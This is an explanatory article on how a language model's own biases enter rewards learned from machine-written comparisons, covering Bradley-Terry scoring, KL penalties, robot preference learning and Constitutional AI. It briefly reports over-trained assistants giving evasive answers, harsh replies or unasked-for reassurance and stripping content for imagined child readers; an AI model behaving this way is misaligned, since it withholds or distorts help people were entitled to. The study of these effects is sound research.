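# How a language model's priors carry into rewards learned from its early synthetic data

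## How rewards are learned and where a model's own examples enter

A learned reward is a scoring rule that a computer fits to examples of better and worse behaviour. Developers use learned rewards to steer the training of AI systems, and these rewards shape much of how assistants built on large language models respond. The method grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Traditionally an engineer wrote that reward by hand, which works poorly where success is hard to define, as it is for a household robot or a conversation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written rule with human judgement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as a method in which a person in the training loop sets the objective and keeps refining it.

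Much of that judgement now comes from language models, which write prompts, answer them and compare the answers, partly because they cost less than people. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. A model's prior is whatever it already favours before it sees the data in question, and it brings that prior to the training data it writes. When a developer starts with a model's examples and adds human data later, the reward may keep the model's assumptions or the human data may correct them, depending on how training turns examples into scores.

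### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a vast amount of text. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the later stages of training at the Allen Institute for AI, gives only the name and the dates in office.

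Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The prediction objective stays the same, but the text now consists of prompts with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Preference optimization follows, using pairs of responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. From these preference pairs, the model can learn what to avoid as well as what to copy. Developers can fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the assistant to score highly on it, or they can train the assistant on the pairs directly. Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers can test a separate reward model in isolation and use it to score new behaviour that nobody has labelled. However, any bias in the reward model carries over to every response it scores.

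The share of machine-written material in these stages has grown quickly. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used about 10,000 mostly human-written examples for SFT, then human comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs. Most of the SFT examples were synthetic and came from a mix of models that included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Recent recipes also include a stage in which a program checks answers to math or coding problems and sets the reward. A model's opinions have little room to enter that kind of reward, but they matter for qualities no program can check, such as tact or caution.

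### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and it ties the difference between two scores to the chance that a judge picks one response over the other:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If response a scores 2 and response b scores 1, the formula predicts that people will pick response a about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 give 73% again, because only the difference counts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict exactly the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A quality that adds equally to both scores in a pair therefore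 cancels out, and the reward model learns nothing about it from the label.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a small layer that turns its internal representation of a response into a single score, r. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If response a scores 2 and response b scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the label favours a and 1.31 when it favours b. Each label pushes on the score gap with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the opposite outcome. That strength is 0.27 for a label favouring a and 0.73 for one favouring b, so the label that contradicts the model's prediction pushes almost three times as hard. When a single comparison is repeated, the pushes balance once the predicted share matches the share in the labels. This mechanism lets later data correct earlier data, and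 it works the same way for human and machine labels.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Once they have a reward model, developers train the assistant against it by reinforcement learning. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has the assistant generate responses, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that score well. Left unchecked, the assistant drifts towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the training maximizes

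average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when they are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty, and the starting model is usually the product of SFT. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is there to keep the assistant near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

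The objective's exact solution is a model that gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward / β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this is a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise describes the starting model as a baseline that encodes "prior knowledge and safe behavior".

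Tuning can turn a mild preference in the reward into nearly uniform behaviour, or leave a rare behaviour rare even when the reward favours it. Suppose a starting model gives blunt and tactful answers equally often, and a reward model predicts a 60% preference for tact. The score gap is 0.41. With β = 0.1, the update multiplies the odds of a tactful answer by 58, and the tuned assistant gives one 98% of the time. Now suppose the starting model is blunt once in a thousand answers, and a perfectly accurate reward favours bluntness by 70 to 30. With β = 1, the assistant is still blunt only about twice in a thousand answers. A habit that persists from the starting model is therefore weak evidence that the reward is biased.

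Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant toward the same optimum without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The assistant's own probabilities then define an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for a response to the starting model's.

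### Four routes for a model's prior

A language model's prior can reach a learned reward through the weights the reward model starts from, the prompts, the responses and the labels.

Priors enter first through the weights, because a reward model inherits almost all of the language model it is built on. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), for example, starts from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, and replaces only its output layer. Training on the comparisons is then usually brief. Lambert gives a single pass over the data as the common practice, to avoid overfitting. Where the comparisons don't determine how a response should be scored, the score depends on the inherited weights, even if careful humans provide every label.

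Developers often give a model a few seed prompts and have it write thousands more, and the resulting collection determines which subjects the comparisons cover. If the model rarely writes questions about, say, a dying parent, the reward is learned with little or no direct evidence about how to answer them, even if nothing in the dataset is wrong.

A model's priors can enter a learned reward through the responses it writes, even when no person or model judges them. Lambert reports that the preference data for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, take the preferred response from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a much smaller model of the same family, so the label depends only on which model wrote the response. Training then rewards whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller, in substance or style. Habits common to both largely cancel out, so pairs that do not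 differ in values provide little training signal about values.

Labels are the most visible route and the easiest to measure. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* reports a test in which a language model judged prompts and response pairs that people had already judged on a public site. The model's labels matched the human ones 68% of the time.

The disagreement in that figure could be noise or bias, which affect the labels differently. Suppose people favour blunt answers 70% of the time and the judge departs from them at random in 32% of cases. The judge's labels would then favour bluntness 57% of the time. Random errors like these weaken the preference but cannot reverse it; the labels would favour bluntness less than half the time only if the errors leaned against it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference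 data "low-noise and high-bias". If that is right, collecting more labels from the same judge reduces the noise but leaves the bias. Replacing the judge with people removes the judge's bias but does not change the weights, prompts or responses.

### Synthetic data as a prior

*Foundation Priors* (Misra, 2025) gives a formula that can be used to decide how much machine-written comparisons should count relative to the same number of human ones. The paper addresses empirical researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents or customers, and is not about reward learning. But the formula applies to any data with a likelihood, and comparisons have one under the Bradley-Terry model.

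Misra argues that synthetic data are draws from a prior and should never be treated as observations. The prior is partly the user's, because people who prompt a model reject output that looks wrong and reword the prompt until the results match their expectations. The dataset they accept therefore reflects their own beliefs as well as the model's. A developer influences a judge's labels in much the same way by rewriting its instructions until the labels seem sensible.

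To put this into a calculation, Misra looks for beliefs that stay as close as possible to the user's original prior while still giving the synthetic data an acceptable likelihood. The solution, which Misra calls the foundation prior, is

ρ(θ | Dₛ, λ) = π(θ) L(Dₛ | θ)^λ / ∫ π(θ) L(Dₛ | θ)^λ dθ

Here θ is the unknown quantity, π(θ) the user's original prior, Dₛ the synthetic data and L their likelihood. The exponent λ is a trust parameter. At λ = 0 the synthetic data drop out, and at λ = 1 they count exactly as real data would. Once real data Dᵣ arrive, their likelihood multiplies in at full strength:

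π(θ | Dᵣ, Dₛ, λ) ∝ L(Dᵣ | θ) L(Dₛ | θ)^λ π(θ)

The influence of the synthetic comparisons depends on λ multiplied by their number. Misra considers λ = 1 troubling because a model can produce comparisons without limit, and at full weight enough of them will outweigh any amount of human data. A developer who combines machine and human comparisons in one training set, with the same loss for each, has in effect chosen λ = 1.

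### A worked count

Suppose a model writes 1,000 comparisons between a blunter and a more tactful answer, and its labels favour the blunter one 40% of the time. People favour it 70% of the time. Let θ be the share that favours bluntness, and start from a flat prior, under which every value of θ is equally likely. After n real comparisons, the most probable value of θ is the weighted share

(400λ + 0.7n) / (1,000λ + n)

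| Trust λ | Synthetic data count as | Real comparisons to reach 50% | Real comparisons to reach 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 comparisons | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 50 comparisons | 25 | 250 |
| 0.001 | 1 comparison | 1 | 5 |

The reward changes sign at 50%. A Bradley-Terry model that fits these shares scores the blunt answer 0.41 below the tactful one at 40%, equal to it at 50%, and 0.62 above it at 65%. At full weight, the first 500 human comparisons only bring the reward to neutral. Each halving of the remaining error then takes more data than the last, and the estimate approaches 70% but never reaches it. With 100,000 synthetic comparisons, which would cost less than $1,000 at Lambert's prices, every figure in the top row is a hundred times larger, and reaching 65% takes half a million human judgements.

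The choice of λ therefore matters a great deal. Misra suggests raising λ until a further increase would no longer make the real data more probable. In this example, with 5,000 real comparisons and a flat prior, that criterion puts λ at about 0.001, so the thousand synthetic comparisons together count as roughly one. Misra also mentions a simpler convention that has the same effect here: giving the entire synthetic set the weight of a single observation.

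*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) estimates the AI judge's bias and subtracts it, whereas discounting only dilutes it. The judge labels pairs that people have already labelled, and the gap between the two sets of labels is used to correct the DPO loss on the much larger machine-labelled set. Applied loosely to the count above, where the judge is at 40% and people are at 70%, the method adds back the 30-point difference and gives 70% at once, with a margin of error that depends mainly on the size of the human set. The method also reweights the human pairs, in case their responses come from a different source than the machine-labelled ones, but reweighting can't help if the human set contains no responses of the relevant kind.

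The order of the data, however, makes no difference to this calculation. With λ = 1 and 5,000 real comparisons, the synthetic data contribute θ^400 (1 − θ)^600 and the real data θ^3,500 (1 − θ)^1,500. Multiplied in either order, they give θ^3,900 (1 − θ)^2,100, which peaks at 3,900 / 6,000, or 65%. Shuffling the two sets together gives the same product. Misra makes the general point that a user may update on the real data before or after the synthetic data and end with the same beliefs. This requires the data to be the same in both orders. If the human comparisons change what the model later writes, the product changes too.

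### When a bias outlasts the correction

Under this arithmetic, synthetic data gains no advantage from arriving first. A bias that survives a large supply of real data must have some other cause, and there are three main candidates.

The real data may contain no information about θ. Suppose all 5,000 human comparisons are between answers that are equally blunt and differ only in accuracy. Their likelihood does not depend on θ, so the estimate stays at 40%. Reducing the weight on the synthetic data to λ = 0.05 does not change the estimate either, because those data are still the only evidence about θ. With a flat prior, a lower λ widens the uncertainty around the estimate without moving it.

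Collecting comparisons from a model already tuned on the learned reward can produce the same shortage by itself. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to the thousand synthetic comparisons and uses it to tune an assistant with β = 0.1, starting from a model that is blunt half the time. As computed earlier, the assistant then answers tactfully 98% of the time. The developer draws two responses per prompt from this assistant and pays people to compare 5,000 such pairs. Only about 170 of the pairs contain one blunt and one tactful answer. Pooling these with the synthetic comparisons at full weight moves the estimate from 40% to 44%. If the pairs had come from the untuned model, about 2,500 would have contained one of each, and the estimate would be 61%. People label the pairs equally honestly in both cases, but in the loop the biased reward affects which responses they are shown.

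The result of training may also depend on the order of the data. Neural networks learn in many small steps, each starting from where the previous one ended, rather than by multiplying likelihoods, which would give the same result in any order. Experiments have measured lasting effects of what a network saw first. If order does matter, two developers who used identical data in different orders could end up with different rewards.

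Under these mechanisms, a bias can persist because little evidence contradicts it, as with the equally blunt pairs and, for the most part, the loop, or it can persist despite contrary evidence. Lock-in means only the second case, in which a bias from early data survives later data that contradict it and are ample enough to overturn it. A reward model at 46% after 250 human comparisons at full weight is not locked in, because simple pooling predicts exactly that figure. The same model would be locked in if it were still at 46% after 5,000 comparisons that directly tested the bias, since pooling predicts 65%. Missing evidence can be supplied by collecting new comparisons between blunt and tactful answers, but a reward model that is still biased after thousands of those probably needs different training, perhaps from a fresh set of weights.

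## A robot reward learned from trajectories written by a language model

In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms using a reward model that was learned from scratch and got its first examples from a language model. They call the method RL-SaLLM-F. The language model's prior can enter the reward through the labels and the example behaviour that the language model writes, but not through inherited weights, because the reward model is a small network with three layers of 256 units and no training on text.

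### Learning from comparisons while the robot acts

In online preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent controls the robot and stores its behaviour in a replay buffer. At intervals, the system draws pairs of short trajectories from the buffer, a judge picks the better one in each pair, and a reward model trains on these choices. The updated reward model then rescores everything in the buffer, and the agent trains on the new scores. This changes the agent's behaviour, which supplies the next pairs.

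The comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. A trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards for its states, such as the positions of the gripper and the object at each step. Many ways of spreading the reward over the steps give the same total, so they fit any label equally well.

Few people will spend hours answering questions during a training run, so most research has used a "scripted teacher", a program that looks up the benchmark's hand-written reward and picks the trajectory with the higher total. This still depends on the hand-written reward that preference learning is supposed to replace. Tu and colleagues instead used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as the teacher, much as Constitutional AI uses a model to compare an assistant's answers.

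### From coordinates to imagined trajectories

In RL-SaLLM-F, the agent first explores for 10,000 steps with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The system then draws 20 pairs of ten-step segments every 5,000 steps, up to 2,000 pairs in a run of 500,000 steps. It writes each segment as text, listing the coordinates of the gripper, the object and the target, and prompts GPT-4o-mini to choose the segment that better achieves the goal. It then repeats the prompt with the two segments swapped and discards the pair if the answers differ. On the four tasks for which Tu and colleagues give figures, this check removed 34% to 38% of the pairs.

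When a pair passes, GPT-4o-mini writes a new trajectory that starts from the same state as the winner and is supposed to reach the goal better. A program checks its length and format. The trajectory then joins the training data, labeled as better than the winner, and no judge reviews that label. The trajectory doesn't have to be physically possible, because the reward model scores only states and the robot never has to carry it out.

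On the button-pressing task, 2,000 queries would leave about 1,270 labelled pairs. Each labelled pair can add one imagined pair, so up to half of the reward model's comparisons include behaviour that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The model fees for a whole run are about two dollars.

### Unreliable early labels

Tu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini had the most trouble comparing trajectories early in training, when all behaviour is poor and neither trajectory comes near the goal. They call this query ambiguity. In a first attempt at button pressing, they simply replaced the scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini in PEBBLE, a widely used preference-learning algorithm. Its labels matched the scripted teacher's 58.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the agent performed poorly throughout. Asking about each pair in both orders raised agreement to 64.8%, and adding imagined trajectories raised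 it to 72.3%. The imagined trajectories helped the agent improve, which gave GPT-4o-mini pairs that were easier to tell apart, but they did not change how it judged them.

These percentages are averages over whole runs, so they show the effect of poor behaviour only indirectly. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that near-identical pairs remain hard for vision-language models much newer than GPT-4o-mini. It tested five such models on pairs of frames from a single demonstration and varied the gap between the frames. When the frames were one to five steps apart, the models declined to choose 76% of the time, and 61.5% of the choices they did make were correct. When the frames were more than 30 steps apart, the models declined 28% of the time, and 99.7% of their choices were correct.

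Tu and colleagues also tried labelling the pairs that failed the check as ties. They briefly report that these pairs harmed the reward model and that discarding them made training more efficient. This may be because the Bradley-Terry loss treats a tie label as evidence that two trajectories are equally good, rather than as a lack of evidence. If the reward model gives one trajectory a 73% chance of winning, a tie label pushes the score gap towards zero with a gradient of magnitude 0.23. If the pair failed the check only because the judge couldn't tell which trajectory was better, that push may erase a real difference.

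Asking in both orders removes answers that depend on the order, but it keeps consistent preferences. In one pair printed by Tu and colleagues, both segments miss the button. The gripper drifts from 0.36 to 0.39 units away in the first segment and closes from 0.51 to 0.49 in the second. GPT-4o-mini picked the second in both orders because the gripper was approaching the button, whereas a reward based on distance alone would favour the first. Neither choice is plainly wrong, but the reward model learns from a label that reflects GPT-4o-mini's judgment of what counts as progress.

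### Success rates

The main experiments cover eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs per method. Tu and colleagues compared RL-SaLLM-F with PEBBLE, which learned from the scripted teacher, and with an agent trained directly on the benchmark's reward. Overall, RL-SaLLM-F did about as well as PEBBLE or better, although it learned more slowly on some tasks. On button pressing and drawer opening, it also matched the agent trained on the benchmark's reward.

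The paper also reports success rates on six tasks alongside those of three methods that derive a reward from pretrained image or video models. RoboCLIP rewards similarity to a demonstration, VLM-RM rewards images that match a text description, and TADPoLe uses a text-conditioned diffusion model. The figures for these three methods come from an earlier publication, so the conditions may differ.

| Task | RL-SaLLM-F | TADPoLe | VLM-RM | RoboCLIP |
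|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 89.5% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Window Open | 84.5% | 74.0% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Button Press | 83.1% | 73.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Drawer Close | 74.1% | 100% | 100% | 44.5% |
| Drawer Open | 61.9% | 45.3% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Handle Pull | 57.1% | 0% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Average | 75.0% | 55.4% | 26.8% | 7.4% |

These results are from 2024, and newer systems have scored higher. Wu and colleagues report an average of 88.9% on a different set of six Meta-World tasks, using a judge that works from images.

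When Tu and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the imagined trajectories, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, hurt performance the most. But training on imagined pairs alone often gave fast early progress followed by instability, so the reward model also needed labelled comparisons of the robot's real behaviour.

### Does the starting material last?

RL-SaLLM-F cannot show whether later human data would correct GPT-4o-mini's assumptions, because GPT-4o-mini supplies every label and the scripted teacher is used only to measure accuracy. A proper test would switch to human labels partway through, on pairs where people and GPT-4o-mini disagree about what matters, and compare the final reward with one learned from the human labels alone. Success rates would not be enough for that comparison, since a robot trained on a reward that favours jerky or roundabout movements can still open the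 drawer.

Two later systems test part of the question by changing or replacing the starting data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, have a language model write programs that move the robot, and they fill the buffer with the resulting trajectories before training starts. They object to RL-SaLLM-F's rule that an imagined trajectory always wins, which they consider highly misleading on harder manipulation tasks, where RL-SaLLM-F struggled early. In PRIMT, language-model and vision-model judges assess the starting trajectories like any other behaviour. When Wang and colleagues removed the starting trajectories on two tasks, learning began more slowly but reached about the same final success. The same judges labelled the data in both versions, however, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the judges' own bias would last.

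SPEAR starts with a reward function that a vision-language model writes as code, using quantities such as the distance between objects. The agent trains on this function until it stops improving, then switches to a separate reward model learned from comparisons. On drawer opening, Wu and colleagues report 86.4% success for SPEAR and 34.8% for Text2Reward, a baseline that uses a model-written reward throughout training. The written reward's weaknesses evidently did not limit the final agent on that task.

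After the switch, the written reward can still affect learning through the behaviour it encouraged. As with the tactful assistant in the earlier example, narrow behaviour yields few comparisons that could correct the reward. In an experiment with a simulated judge, the switch alone led to 67.0% success, and mixing in periods of random movement raised this to 88.3%. SPEAR also learned three tasks on a physical robot, using 500 to 720 comparisons for each, with a vision-language model as the judge throughout.

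### Human labels added to model feedback

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with human labels alone. Its system, PrefVLM, uses a vision-language model to score how well each image matches the task description, and it labels the trajectory with the higher total as the better one. Across five Meta-World tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels added to the machine labels matched PEBBLE trained on 2,000 human labels. Machine labels alone did not produce meaningful success. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested a successor, ROVED, on eight tasks in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*. ROVED needed 50% to 80% fewer trusted labels than PEBBLE.

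These savings do not show that people can undo the effects of starting with machine labels, because both systems use their first 250 trusted labels before the machine labelling begins. It is also doubtful that people supplied the trusted labels. The PrefVLM paper describes no annotators, and the ROVED paper describes an "oracle" that may be a person or a larger model. ROVED's experiments ran PEBBLE with as many as 30,000 labels, so the labels more likely came from a program.

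Both systems also contain a filter that could preserve an early error. They compare each machine label with the current reward model's prediction and keep the labels that fit. They reverse a label if the reward model gives it a probability below one in a thousand, and may send labels in between to the human or oracle. A reversed label trains the reward model towards its existing prediction instead of strongly against it. This helps when the prediction is right, but if early labels have taught the reward model something false, the filter can turn correct later labels into further support for the mistake. Ghosh and colleagues found that filtering PrefVLM's machine labels without any initial human labels amplified the errors.

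Trusted labels may also help only briefly if the machine labeller stays the same. In one ROVED experiment, Ghosh and colleagues trained the reward model on both trusted and machine labels but left the vision-language model unadapted, and success rose and then fell. Performance held up in the full system, which also uses the trusted labels to adapt the labeller. Because the unadapted model kept producing poor labels throughout training, the decline is not lock-in from early data. It does suggest that a developer should correct the source of the labels as well as the reward learned from them.

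*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot with rewards that a model proposes and human comparisons select. The researchers collected 100 human comparisons of robot trajectories and had a vision-language model propose several step-by-step reward sequences for each trajectory. They kept the sequences whose totals best matched the human choices, trained a reward model on them, and held it fixed for two rounds of robot training. Success reached nearly 100%. But the comparisons can only select from what the model proposes, so a quality missing from every proposal will stay out of the reward. The paper does not compare this reward with one learned from human labels alone.

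*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to having people correct a reward after a language model has started it, in a study of a feeding robot. Ten language-model agents wrote programs to score the robot's behaviour, and the system used the combined scores to label pairs of trajectories. Ten participants first stated their expectations, then watched the robot at three points during training and commented on it. After each round, the agents rewrote their scoring programs, and the system relabelled its stored trajectories before retraining the reward model. Participants rated the result above both the original pretrained robot and a version that used a single language model.

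Relabelling has the same effect on the old labels as setting Misra's trust parameter to zero. The reward model could still retain something from the old labels unless its training restarts from fresh weights. Some researchers periodically reset an agent's network because of a similar concern. The participants' comments affected the reward only through programs that language models wrote, and the study includes no reward learned from the participants' own comparisons.

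## Constitutional AI: harmlessness comparisons labelled by a model

Constitutional AI is a method for training an assistant in which people write principles and a language model applies them. The principles affect the reward only through a model's interpretation of them, as the participants' comments did in the feeding-robot study. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed the method at the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. People labelled which answers were more helpful, but the researchers used no human labels for harmlessness.

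### Rewriting answers, then comparing them

The process starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, so it went along with many harmful requests. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these, and a pretrained model wrote the rest after seeing examples. The assistant answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time using an instruction drawn at random from a list of 16. In one example, the assistant first recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then revises its answer to call this an invasion of privacy and advise against it.

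Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with helpful answers to 135,296 human-written prompts. The fine-tuned model wrote two new answers to each of the harmful prompts. A judge, which they call the feedback model, received the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one of 16 further principles. One of these favours the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the probability that the judge replies "A" rather than "B".

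Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on the 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to tune the SFT model against that reward model.

The judge's prior affects the reward most directly through the labels, but models also wrote about three quarters of the harmful prompts and every answer in the harmlessness comparisons. The human labels concern helpfulness on other prompts, so they would do little to correct the judge if, for example, it wrongly preferred a gentle refusal to a blunt one. The study therefore tests whether machine labels can establish a reward, but not whether later human labels would correct it.

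### How the judge's confidence becomes a reward

In the main version, the judge was a pretrained model with no training as an assistant. Its probabilities came from pretraining, steered by the principle and a few worked examples in the prompt. Bai and colleagues used them as soft labels. If the judge gives A a probability p, the loss is

−p log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

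Soft labels pass on the strength of the judge's preference as well as its direction. If the judge gives response A a probability p of being the less harmful of two, the training loss is lowest when the reward model also gives A a probability of p, which means a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)). The gap is 0.41 when p is 60% and 2.20 when p is 90%. A hard label records only the winner, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

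Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. They checked the calibration on 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked. The check measured agreement with those researchers, so it is weaker evidence of calibration on pairs about which reasonable people differ.

In a second version, the helpful assistant acted as judge and reasoned in writing before it chose. This reasoning usually led it to commit to one answer, with a probability near 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, because without the limit the final assistant gave more extreme responses. When the reward model scores two answers equally, a label of 40% or 60% produces a gradient of size 0.1 on the difference between the scores, compared with 0.5 for a label of 0% or 100%.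 But the limit doesn't change the direction of a bias, and tuning with a weak penalty can still amplify it, as in the earlier example of tact.

### Results and over-training

Crowdworkers talked with pairs of models and chose the better response, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model snapshots. They judged the Constitutional AI models more harmless than equally helpful models trained on human labels for both qualities. The Constitutional AI models also almost never gave evasive answers.

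Part of that advantage comes from a change in instructions. For these tests, Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers who labelled the older harmlessness data had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues think their labels probably rewarded evasion. The human-trained models therefore scored lower because of evasiveness they had learned from those labels.

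With too much reinforcement learning, the new assistant became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Asked whether white people are superior, it rejected the idea, then told the questioner that they were valued and that it was there to listen. If the judge slightly preferred warm phrases in individual comparisons, training could have amplified that preference and produced the reassurance, although Bai and colleagues did not trace the cause. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help, but they did not report how much.

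### What the principles leave open

The principles name racism, sexism, violence and illegal advice, which settles many obvious cases, but they don't define harm or specify how to weigh one harm against another. An example about shoplifting shows that a particular principle can change an answer. One of the 16 critique instructions concerns suitability for young children. In the last round of the example, the model objected that mentioning illegality might be too intense for children and removed it from the answer, although nothing in the prompt suggested that a child was asking.

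Other results suggest that the revisions became less harmful largely because of the model's general idea of harm. Changing the number of principles had no significant effect on the revisions' harmlessness scores. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers, and skipping the critiques made little difference. The critiques therefore don't reliably explain why the answers changed.

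The final assistant also had opinions on matters the principles never mention, such as the environment. When asked about plastic straws, it called them wasteful and environmentally harmful. The model trained on human labels also recommended alternatives to plastic straws, so the view could come from pretraining or from the helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they had left behaviour to "generalization patterns from pretraining that are not under our direct control".

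### Cheap comparisons before expensive ones

Constitutional AI mixes its machine and human comparisons in one training set. A year earlier, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had trained the reward model in two stages. The first, which they call preference-model pretraining, used comparisons that were easy to collect, mostly from people's behaviour online: 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, both ranked by votes, and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, where the version with vandalism removed counted as better. The second stage used a much smaller set for the task of interest, such as summaries ranked by people.

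The early stage improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, and it helped more when later training used 500 pairs than when it used 5,000. It also worked better when Askell and colleagues replaced each ranking with two separate judgements, one that the better text was good and one that the worse text was bad. The simpler format's advantage was about five percentage points after 500 later pairs and two after 5,000. Their explanation is that a detailed early ranking often conflicts with the later one, and the model must unlearn it.

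Askell and colleagues tested this idea with 676 meaningless symbols ranked in a random order. Some models first learned a scrambled version of the order, and then all the models trained on the correct one. The more scrambled the early order, the more correct comparisons a model needed to reach a given accuracy. Models that began with a heavily scrambled order learned more slowly than one with no early stage. A wrong early reward can therefore take more data to correct, but they report only this slower learning, which falls short of lock-in.

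Another of their results is closer to lock-in. When the early stage on Reddit used only the comparison loss, the reward model did better at first on later tasks but eventually fell behind a model that had skipped the stage. Askell and colleagues suspect that it had learned trivial cues, such as length. This did not happen when the model was also trained to predict the words of the better text during the early stage. The comparison loss alone seems to have done lasting damage to the features the model used, rather than left it with a lasting standard for judging answers.

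Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, also use no votes. They split passages of mathematical web text in two and train a reward model to score each passage's true continuation above the continuations of other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons without a judge. Training on 11 million tokens, or word fragments, raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by up to 7.7 percentage points.

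Fan and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on the same curated preference data, most of it from people. The table gives the gains on RewardBench 2 in percentage points.

| Starting model | Maths | Safety | Other subjects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.7 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Base model after the web-text stage | 21.4 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
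| Instruction-tuned model | 19.4 | 22.6 | 7.8 | 13.1 |

The models' gains from identical comparisons thus depended on their earlier training. The gain on safety tripled after a stage that used only mathematical text. Fan and colleagues suggest that the web-trained model forgot some of what it had learned when the data changed, which may explain its small gain on other subjects. Safety accuracy also dropped when the data changed, but then rose past its earlier level. These scores measure accuracy across many questions, so they cannot show whether any particular preference from the early stage survived.

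### How AI labels differ from human ones

Training on AI labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) was the first direct comparison of AI and human labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained reward models on the same response pairs, labelled either by humans or by Google's PaLM 2 Large.

Human evaluators compared each model with its SFT starting point. On summaries, they preferred the model trained on AI labels 71% of the time and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference between the two models was statistically significant. Evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless for the model trained on AI labels, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels. The human harmlessness labels came from Anthropic's earlier data collection, so the harmlessness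 result is not fully independent support for the result of Bai and colleagues.

Policies can have similar win rates even when they were trained on different rewards. Even with the best prompts, the judge agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues also found that combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

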